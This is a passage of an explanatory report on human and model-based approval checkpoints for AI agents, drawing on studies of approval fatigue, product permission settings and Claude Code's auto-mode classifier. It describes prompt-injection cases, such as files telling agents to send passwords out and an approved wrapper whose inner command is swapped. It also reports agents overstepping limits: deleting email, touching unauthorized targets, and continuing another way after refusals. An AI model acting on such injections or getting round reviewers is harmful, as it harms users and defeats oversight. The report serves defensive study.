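The triage model made its decisions before the study, and they were the same for every participant. It allowed eight actions and referred ten to participants, including all seven unrequested ones, so an unrequested action ran in this group only if the participant approved it. Removing the eight harmless prompts didn't make people more selective. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts.

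The gap of 20.1 percentage points between individual approval and standing rules has a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The group with standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the triage group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either. They saved an estimated 13 seconds compared with individual approval, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

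Participants had to make most decisions themselves because 114 of the 140 rules were set to "ask". In total, the assistant attempted 245 unrequested actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133. Those 133 made up 90% of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

This group also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions when a prompt appeared. For reading private messages, the rate was 74%, compared with 35% among people who were asked to approve every action. Some of that gap is due to selection, because participants who strongly objected could choose "never" and would then see no prompt. But selection can't explain the group's lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Writing rules may have made people feel protected already, but Yan's data can't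 establish the reason. In 24 of the 56 matched cases where participants had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, they later approved it.

The application first assigned people to the three designs at random, but Yan later recruited more people only for standing rules, because that group was smaller. These later participants may have differed from the rest. Among the 94 usable participants from the original random assignment, the gap between standing rules and individual approval was 25.0 points, so the later recruitment didn't create it. But only 16 of them wrote rules, and the interval is wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

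Not every approval was a mistake from the participant's point of view. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate to 68%. Participants also made these decisions in a simulation, with none of their own money or data at risk.

### Why the two catch rates differ so much

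Fatigue within a session explains little of the gap between 13.6% and 60%, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The studies differed in several ways that could have affected their results. In Yan's simulation, seven in 18 requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among what could be dozens of routine prompts. Yan's participants had no other work and were told to decide as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study. They also had to recognize danger in a command, whereas Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages". Finally, the studies counted different things as failures. A person may reasonably want an unrequested lounge pass but is unlikely to want a destructive command.

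Two other experiments fit this explanation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. With an ordinary approval prompt, participants blocked 45% of the violations. Like Yan's participants, they were there to review requests, and bad requests were common.

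In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people instead did realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Nothing primed the participants to expect a security test, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. That figure counts people who noticed the attack, not people who blocked it, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, the low rates come from people who were busy with a task and had no reason to expect an attack.

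None of these experiments varied only the share of bad requests, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. Hossain and colleagues recommend such a test because they expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare.

An ordinary user at a Rule of Two checkpoint is probably more like Anthropic's testers than Yan's participants, because the user wants the agent to finish the job and attacks are rare. The rule reduces the number of prompts by requiring approval only when all three properties are present, which should raise the share that deserve attention. But Yan's triage group also saw fewer, more suspicious prompts and did no better.

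The catch rate determines how much protection a checkpoint adds. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is at most *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a hijack and *L* is the greatest loss it could cause. If a person must approve every harmful call and catches a share *c* of them, the bound falls to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. A catch rate of 13.6% leaves 86% of the original bound, and a catch rate of 60% leaves 40%.

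Attackers can also try more than once. If a reviewer had a 60% chance of catching each harmful call, independent of the others, at least one of three would get through 78% of the time. A real reviewer might become suspicious after the first attempt, but only if they recognized it as an attack rather than another of the agent's mistakes.

### What happens outside experiments

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Reports of real damage describe failures that such tasks leave out.

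*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated impact. The paper identified user review as a cause in 105 reports, often alongside model errors or gaps in the surrounding software.

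In 80 of the 105 reports, the actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned the prompts off. Experiments that show every participant a prompt do not measure this failure. In 31 reports, some of which are among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a person who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped, because it didn't show the harmful part.

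The reports can't show how often people catch unsafe actions, because people post about damage they noticed and rarely about an approval prompt that prevented it. In at least some cases, the affected user never found out and a security researcher reported the problem. Among cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped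 caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

About 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention to catch an agent's own mistakes, but it works less well against an attacker, who can try to make the harmful request look expected. Deadlines can also reduce scrutiny. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing.

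Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour and did not observe them at work. Other studies give reasons to doubt such accounts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Yan's participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident, because they had run only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

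Even a correct refusal may not stop an unsafe action. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. The researchers want tools to let people reject an entire approach as well as a single call. They also warn against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may keep approving only because they are tired or facing a deadline.

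### Remedies that researchers have tested

Most products try to reduce fatigue by asking less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security designs, describes letting users approve whole plans or write their own rules. Yan tested written rules and model triage, and both cut the number of prompts substantially without improving the blocking rate. The sessions were short, though, and fewer prompts may help more over a full working day.

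The evidence is stronger for giving reviewers better information. Hossain and colleagues studied requests whose danger comes from earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note from a vendor makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. This final request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

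Each participant used one of four displays:

- A short description of the action led people to approve 55.0% of the violations.
- Adding the exact arguments of the call reduced this to 43.3%.
- Adding the user's original restriction and a complete log of events reduced it to 32.5%.
- The same facts, arranged around one statement of what the action would do, reduced it to 24.2%.

For the invoice example, that last display would state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It's unclear whether the rearrangement itself helped. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the statement, but the interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against. Each display had only 20 users, and the analysis wasn't preregistered. Neither display did better than the other on violations that depended on several intermediate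 steps.

People also took longer to decide with the statement of consequences. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. At that rate, fifty decisions would take nearly half an hour. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% to 86%. Statements of consequences may suit a few important checkpoints better than a stream of routine ones.

A clearer display can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

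Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and make the claim easy to check. Other security warnings often increased trust in the agent, perhaps because they made it appear open about its risks. The researchers also used their simulated attacks as training. More than 90% of the participants who perceived the risks said they would be more cautious, but this doesn't show that they became better at catching later attacks.

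Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files the command affected and undo the changes. The user reviews the actual changes at the end of the job instead of approving commands in advance.

In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed separate, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. These tests show that a user can still reject a harmful change, but they don't show that a tired person would find it in the final list. Nobody can undo reading a password or sending an email, so YoloFS still has to ask before the agent opens sensitive files.

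### Planted errors, rotation and separate roles

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects several other remedies for people who oversee agents, drawn from research on automation and human attention. It is a position paper and reports no trial of its own.

One proposal is to plant known errors among the requests and see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic used the same technique in its experiment to measure how well testers caught unsafe commands. To do this safely, it changed the text on the screen and made sure that approval ran nothing harmful. It planted only one command per person, so the experiment didn't test whether regular planted errors keep people alert.

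Even a few planted errors would separate good reviewers from poor ones. Someone who catches 90% would miss two in a row only 1% of the time, while someone who catches 13.6% would do so about 75% of the time. Regular tests would also make bad requests less rare, which might help if reviewers miss them partly because they are rare. But reviewers could learn to recognize the planted errors and still miss an attacker's requests.

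Mitchell and colleagues also suggest compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between different kinds of work. The performance of Anthropic's testers declined after 50 prompts, which gives some reason to try these measures, but the experiment didn't include a break, so it can't show whether people recover. If rest only restored the testers to their early-session performance, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

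Some proposals slow the reviewer down. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about the assumption behind the approval. An organization could also monitor whether reviewers spend less time on each request while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could wait a few seconds before clicking without reading any more.

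The person who asked for the work usually wants it finished, and each refusal delays it. Separating the roles of requester and reviewer addresses this motive to approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. In the shop that receives a request for a dishwasher invoice, a colleague with no target for closing customer enquiries could decide whether to send the invoice. A person using an assistant at home seldom has anyone else to review its actions.

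## What does the rule cost in usefulness, and how do products settle it?

The main objection to the Rule of Two is that the agents people want most need all three properties, so careful checkpoints would constantly slow them down.

In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) promotes Google's Chrome browser to businesses with the example of an agent for recruiters. The agent scans public profiles on networking sites and creates files on promising candidates in the company's applicant system. Anyone can write a profile (A), the applicant system holds private records (B), and creating a file changes that system (C). Without A, the recruiter has to find the candidates herself, and without C, she has to copy their details into the system by hand.

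Meta concedes that human approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for background work. It can be disruptive because if an agent working overnight needs approval for a tool call at one in the morning, the software must either wake the agent's owner or wait until morning. It can be ineffective because an owner who is woken hasn't followed the work and may be unable to judge the call.

Some background work avoids both problems by producing a proposal for a person to review. Anthropic says the company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. This works because the engineers can still reject the changes at that point. It wouldn't work for emails sent overnight, which nobody can recall.

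Anthropic also gives a rough measure of how much prompts reduce output. Among its business customers, people who let a model review the agent's actions submit about 25% more code changes than others. But keen users may be more likely to adopt that mode, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

The objection doesn't refute the reasoning behind the rule. The abilities that make an agent with all three properties useful also make it dangerous, because an attacker who hijacks the model can use them. The dispute is over how much usefulness a developer has to give up for a given reduction in risk, which depends on the task.

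### What each design costs for one inbox

Meta suggests that developers compare designs by "user friction or limits on capabilities", but gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose Email-Bot's owner receives 40 messages a day, 24 from people on his list of trusted contacts and 16 from new customers, shops, newsletters and spammers. Twelve need a reply, eight from contacts and four from others.

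| Design | Messages the bot can read | Replies it can send | Approvals a day | Work left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted senders [BC] | 24 | 8 | 0 | Read 16 messages, write 4 replies |
| No private data [AC] | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Approved recipients [AB] | 40 | 8 | 0 | Send 4 replies from the bot's drafts |
| Checkpoint per reply [AB] | 40 | 12 | 12 | Check 12 drafts |

Restricting senders removes the need for prompts, but the owner gets no help with a new customer's first enquiry. The figure of 24 is an upper limit, because a contact may forward a stranger's text. The software also has to keep strangers' old messages out of the bot's inbox searches.

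Without private data, the bot can't read any of the day's real mail, because the mail is itself private.

If the agent can send only to approved recipients, the owner keeps the summaries and most of the automatic replies. He still has to decide on the four remaining drafts, but he does so in his own mail program. The risk of phishing messages to his contacts remains.

With the checkpoint, the bot keeps every function but needs twelve approvals a day, or 3,000 in a working year of 250 days. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took between 16 and 33 seconds depending on the display. At that rate, twelve approvals would take three to seven minutes a day, which is probably less time than writing twelve replies. If the bot also archives or deletes 25 messages, asking about each one would raise the total to 37 approvals, or to 13 if it asked once about the complete list.

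A developer can combine the last two designs, so that the agent sends replies to contacts automatically and the owner approves the rest. The owner then gets all twelve replies sent with only four approvals, but accepts the risk to his contacts. This is probably the best trade-off for this inbox. It would save far fewer approvals in a shop's enquiries inbox, where nearly every reply goes to a stranger.

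### Frequent prompts or hidden review

Commercial agents seldom offer such a middle course. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions, then tried out five commercial agents. They looked at how much control users have over the rules because a single rule doesn't suit everyone. For example, a vendor might let the agent send passport details only to recognized airlines, but one customer may want to send them to a specialist travel agency and another may never want them sent.

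The proposals, most of them academic, had three recurring aims:

- Twelve tried to spare users the work of writing rules, for example by accepting ordinary language or by predicting what the user would allow.
- Eleven expressed their rules in a formal system, such as labels for secret and public data.
- Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, a category in which Michael and Roesner include asking the user each time.

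None of the 21 proposals achieved all three. Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, was one of the two that came closest, but it fell short because it relies on asking the user. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions.

To test the commercial products, Michael and Roesner set up new accounts in late May and early June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They then assigned tasks under each available setting, revoked the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access. The products tended either to prompt users frequently or to make automatic decisions that users could barely see or control.

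ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode and its agent mode were at opposite extremes. Chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed permission to open it.

Anthropic's Claude chatbot had the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without prompting the user, and the browser's log listed the call as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user couldn't turn the behaviour off without disconnecting the tool or blocking the action. A developer who used that setting as a Rule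 of Two checkpoint would have been relying on a model's guess about what the user wanted.

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked users for access to a folder but gave them no way to revoke an old session's access. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was more open about automatic review. Automatic review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off only for all tools in a session at once.

Michael and Roesner could observe these products only from outside, and vendors change them often. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that from the following week a model would review actions by default in new sessions of most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The settings that Michael and Roesner describe apply to a tool, a folder or a whole session, and none of them depends on whether the session has already combined strangers' text with private data.

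### Users who turn the prompts off

Users who find the prompts too frequent can often stop them. In the command-line version of Claude Code, the agent asks before running commands in Bash, a program that executes typed commands, but a user can write an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic published figures on this version for June 2026.

Of active users, 49.5% had written at least one allow-rule for Bash, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule gives almost as much freedom as the first, since a script can contain almost anything. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so the share of users who have in effect approved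 everything in advance could be about 48% in the first case or about 24% in the second.

62% of users had at least once either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. Skipping the prompts is a drastic choice, but clicking "don't ask again" may be a modest one, so the clearest figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start with the prompts switched off.

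Anthropic used these figures to argue for its own automatic reviewer, and they describe programmers rather than users of an email assistant. Some of the sessions without prompts may also have run in disposable environments where little could go wrong. Still, the figures are based on observed behaviour rather than self-reports. One customer, Gusto, told Anthropic that fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

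A checkpoint protects only the sessions in which it is on. Earlier, the bound on expected loss with a checkpoint was *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, where *c* is the share of harmful calls that the person catches. If users switch the checkpoint off in a share *d* of sessions, and attacks are spread evenly over all sessions, the bound becomes

*p* × (1 − (1 − *d*) × *c*) × *L*.

If a quarter of sessions are unprotected, a checkpoint with the 60% catch rate from Yan's experiment leaves 55% of the original bound instead of 40%. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, it leaves 90% instead of 86%. The real loss of protection could be greater, because people may be more likely to turn off prompts for long jobs, in which the agent reads and does more.

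The average also doesn't show what happens to an individual user. Meta labels Email-Bot [AB] when a person checks every message before it goes out. If the owner clicks "always allow", the agent has all three properties and no supervision, though its tools and documentation haven't changed. Developers should therefore record whether the checkpoint is on, and an organization can prevent employees from disabling it. But if the prompts stay as frequent, some employees may switch to an agent the organization doesn't control.

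Developers comparing designs should therefore consider how often users leave each checkpoint on. As an invented example, suppose one checkpoint covers every harmful call but stays on in only 75% of sessions, while another covers 80% of harmful calls and stays on in 95% of sessions. The second interrupts users much less often, yet each covers about 75% of harmful calls in practice, so the stricter design isn't automatically safer.

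### A popular agent with all three properties

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email, shows how much people want an agent without these limits. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of agent platforms, reports that OpenClaw had more than three million monthly users by late April 2026. OpenClaw also had over 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though starring a project only bookmarks it.

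Its owner sends it requests through a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A program that runs continuously on the owner's computer passes each request to a language model, which chooses a tool, reads the result and continues until the job is done. The March 2026 version that Li, Shu and colleagues examined had no default limit on the number of steps. The tools could run commands, change files and contact websites with all the rights of the owner's user account.

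The agent therefore reads outsiders' web pages and emails (A), can reach the owner's files and passwords (B), and can act on the computer and online (C). The model and the tools run inside the same program, with no barrier between the part that reads hostile text and the part that holds the privileges. A successful injection can also write instructions into the agent's memory file, which the program loads each time it starts.

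OpenClaw asks for approval before some actions, such as running commands and deleting files, and the owner can choose "allow always". Li, Shu and colleagues report, without giving a percentage, that a Microsoft security assessment found most users choose it. Because of one published flaw, the saved permission covered a wrapper (a command that launches another command) but not the command inside it. An attacker could replace the inner command after the owner had approved the wrapper, and it would run without a new prompt.

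OpenClaw's documentation says there is no "perfectly secure" setup and advises owners to start with the smallest access that still works. The project provides ready-made configurations that restrict the agent's tools, and a built-in audit that checks whether strangers can trigger the agent and whether an injection could lead to commands, file changes or network requests. A careful owner could use these to remove one of the rule's three properties. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, the project's security advisor, Jamieson O'Reilly, says he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business.

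OpenClaw's popularity is evidence that people want all three properties together. It is weaker evidence that they have weighed the risk, because they can install the agent without learning what a prompt injection could make it do.

### Checks before consequential actions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, advises them to assume that whatever the agent reads is untrusted, which amounts to assuming property A. It then advises them to limit the agent's access to what the task needs (B) and to require an independent check before the agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers (C). It doesn't tell them to remove a particular property.

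The guide suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else has to decide. For a coding agent that can propose a change but not merge it into the product, that would be making a bad proposal. The guide also tells companies to test tools both individually and in combination.

OpenAI's guide is stricter than Meta's rule about production changes. Meta's High-Velocity Internal Coder may change production systems without supervision as long as software filters what it reads. OpenAI's guide calls for an enforced limit and a defined approval for any production change, regardless of who wrote the input. This would also catch some of the agent's own mistakes, but it requires more checks.

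Some of these checks can be automated. The guide accepts fixed policies, such as a payment limit, and allows a second model to flag doubtful cases, but says such advisory checks should "never be the only protection" against effects that must not happen automatically. In its example, an invoice agent notices an expiring subscription for document-signing software and tries to renew it to continue its work. The supplier and the amount may both be within policy, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, and an employee would recognize the new commitment and ask first.

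The guide also acknowledges that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users "toward less governed alternatives", so it recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening the agent's access as evidence accumulates. It reports no data on how companies that follow this advice fare.

### ChatGPT without live connections

OpenAI also offers a setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes most of property C. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry private data to an attacker's site. Agent mode and Deep Research are unavailable, and ChatGPT can't download files.

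Lockdown Mode leaves ChatGPT close to an [AB] configuration. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection and make an answer wrong, so property A remains. Property B remains too, because the user's memory and uploaded files stay available. The user loses up-to-date search results and the features that make ChatGPT an agent.

Lockdown Mode doesn't ask a person to approve each risky action. It even stops users from approving network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. A personal user decides once, by turning the mode on, but can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces that an organization manages, administrators choose which connected apps and actions remain available. If the Lockdown role blocks something a member wants, a workspace owner has to remove the member from that role.

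The mode doesn't automatically disable every app in a managed workspace, so the administrators' choices matter. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything an attacker might see. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so the same person may have a locked-down chatbot and a coding agent that can reach the internet.

OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which it intends for people such as executives and security teams. Other users see "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features, including Codex's network access, with an explanation of what might go wrong. Users decide in the settings whether to use these features, before they have a particular task or attack to consider, and the labels don't remove any of the rule's properties.

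### Where Chrome stops to ask

Google's design for agents in Chrome keeps all three properties but narrows each. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the browser limits each task to a set of relevant origins (roughly, websites). The full design has one list of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. The first version included only the second list. An agent collecting a recipe's ingredients from one site and ordering them from another would have no access to the user's bank. Chrome also restricts web addresses that the model composes to ones already known to be public, as OpenAI does.

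The browser asks the user for confirmation at several points:

- before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services
- before it signs in with a password from Google's password manager
- before it makes a purchase, sends a message or does something else of consequence

The first of these relies on a deterministic check. For the last, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", and that Google keeps improving the accuracy of the classifiers involved. Berschadski, writing eight months later, says Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, and names contracts, financial transactions and mass emails. Neither reports how often Chrome misses an action that should have triggered a question.

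Restricting which origins an agent can access helps when the hostile text and the private data are on different sites. It does little for an agent that works in webmail, because strangers' messages, the user's private mail and the button for sending a reply are all on one site. An agent that answers email needs access to that site, so the protection comes from the confirmation before sending and from a second model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal.

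*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington project, gives a reason not to rely only on the separation between sites. The researchers stole data across sites through OpenAI's Atlas browser. They found that Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions for the same attack if an injection succeeded.

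## Can a model replace the human reviewer?

Meta's exception lets an agent combine all three properties if a person approves its actions or the developer has "another reliable means of validation". A second model is an obvious candidate because it can check actions at any hour without fatigue. Meta is researching this approach through oversight agents and LlamaFirewall, its open-source software for protecting agents.

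A model might be a dependable reviewer even when the agent isn't, because the reviewer can have an easier job. It can compare a proposed tool call with the user's request without ever reading the hostile text. The Rule of Two exists because models can't reliably recognize and refuse injections, and Meta intends it to lapse once they can. A reviewer that had to recognize injections reliably would therefore become available only once it was no longer needed.

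The word "another" implies that Meta counts human approval as reliable, although Anthropic's testers approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands in their prompts. If "reliable" means no worse than that, a model could qualify while approving most dangerous commands. "Reliable" could also mean that the reviewer withstands an attacker who studies it and keeps trying, which is how Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve defences. A model that catches more dangerous commands than distracted people do may still fail that test.

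### How auto mode reviews a tool call

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to allow most of the tool calls that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains the design. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test, and the agent opens a file containing an instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation".

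1. Before the file's text enters the context window, a detector scans it. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning but still passes the text on.
2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks the user's own rules on what to allow, deny or ask about. Auto mode ignores allow-rules that would cover almost any command, such as one for every Python script.
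3. Calls that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, run without review.
4. A model called the classifier reviews the remaining calls, including most commands and requests to outside services. It first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it considers the same call again with written reasoning, and the second answer decides.
5. An allowed call runs. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

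The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not their results or the agent's explanations. In the example, it never reads the malicious file or any argument the hijacked agent might make for obeying it. It only has to judge whether a user who asked for a working test also wanted the agent to send passwords to a stranger.

The classifier became worse at catching overreach when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

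In auto mode, the classifier is meant to refuse some calls whatever the user says. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and they include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognize that a call sends secrets out, so enforcement isn't deterministic.

A deny rule in the settings is deterministic because ordinary code blocks every matching call. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee. The classifier also follows instructions in the conversation, such as "don't push", but compaction can remove the message that contains them. Summer Yue said her agent lost its instruction to wait this way.

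The return to manual approval works only when someone is there to answer. According to the March description, the software ended an unattended run when it reached the limit of three or twenty refusals. In the later documentation, the software blocks the refused call but lets the agent continue, so a hijacked agent could keep trying variations overnight.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. All Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late October, Anthropic was preparing to extend it to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Newer Anthropic documentation lists it as the default for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions in version 2.1.283 and later, without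 the earlier restriction to certain plans. Users and administrators can still choose another default.

At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The later documentation requires no isolation and describes a sandbox as an additional layer of defence. Many people will now rely on the classifier without having chosen it, so the tests published between the launch and the later documentation matter more than they would for an optional feature.

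### Mistakes about what the user agreed to

In March, Anthropic reported error rates for three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few real cases, the true rate for that last set could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

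In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

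*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an independent test of this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request authorizes the agent to act on certain targets, but the system also contains similar targets that the agent must not touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also lists other people's jobs.

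The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one unauthorized target, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81%. Two separate problems contributed:

- The agent made 93 of the changes by editing files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Fifty-one of those edits were unsafe, and all of them went through.
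- The classifier reviewed the other 160 actions and allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

The unreviewed edits happened because the test environment often lacked the usual command, so the agent changed the underlying record instead. For example, when it couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it removed their entries from a list. In a real company, editing such a list would often leave the files intact, so the benchmark probably overstates this problem for cloud storage. The benchmark is more realistic for projects whose files directly control live systems.

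Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. A model graded the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44. The benchmark contains no prompt injection, and the researchers ran it before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The results still show that the classifier is weak when a dangerous call resembles what the user asked for, and a skilled attacker would try to produce such calls.

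### Planted attacks and flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot that Anthropic described in August. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to steal data, into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

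Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic could tune it on the shared attacks. If the classifier had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks before it was improved, its new miss rate on those would be about 8%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch individual examples. But the announcement doesn't describe a further round where Apollo studied the improved classifier and designed new attacks against it, as a determined attacker would.

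Anthropic also analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 on a ten-point scale.

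This comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, since users chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, more of the work that could damage live systems happened under manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

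### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

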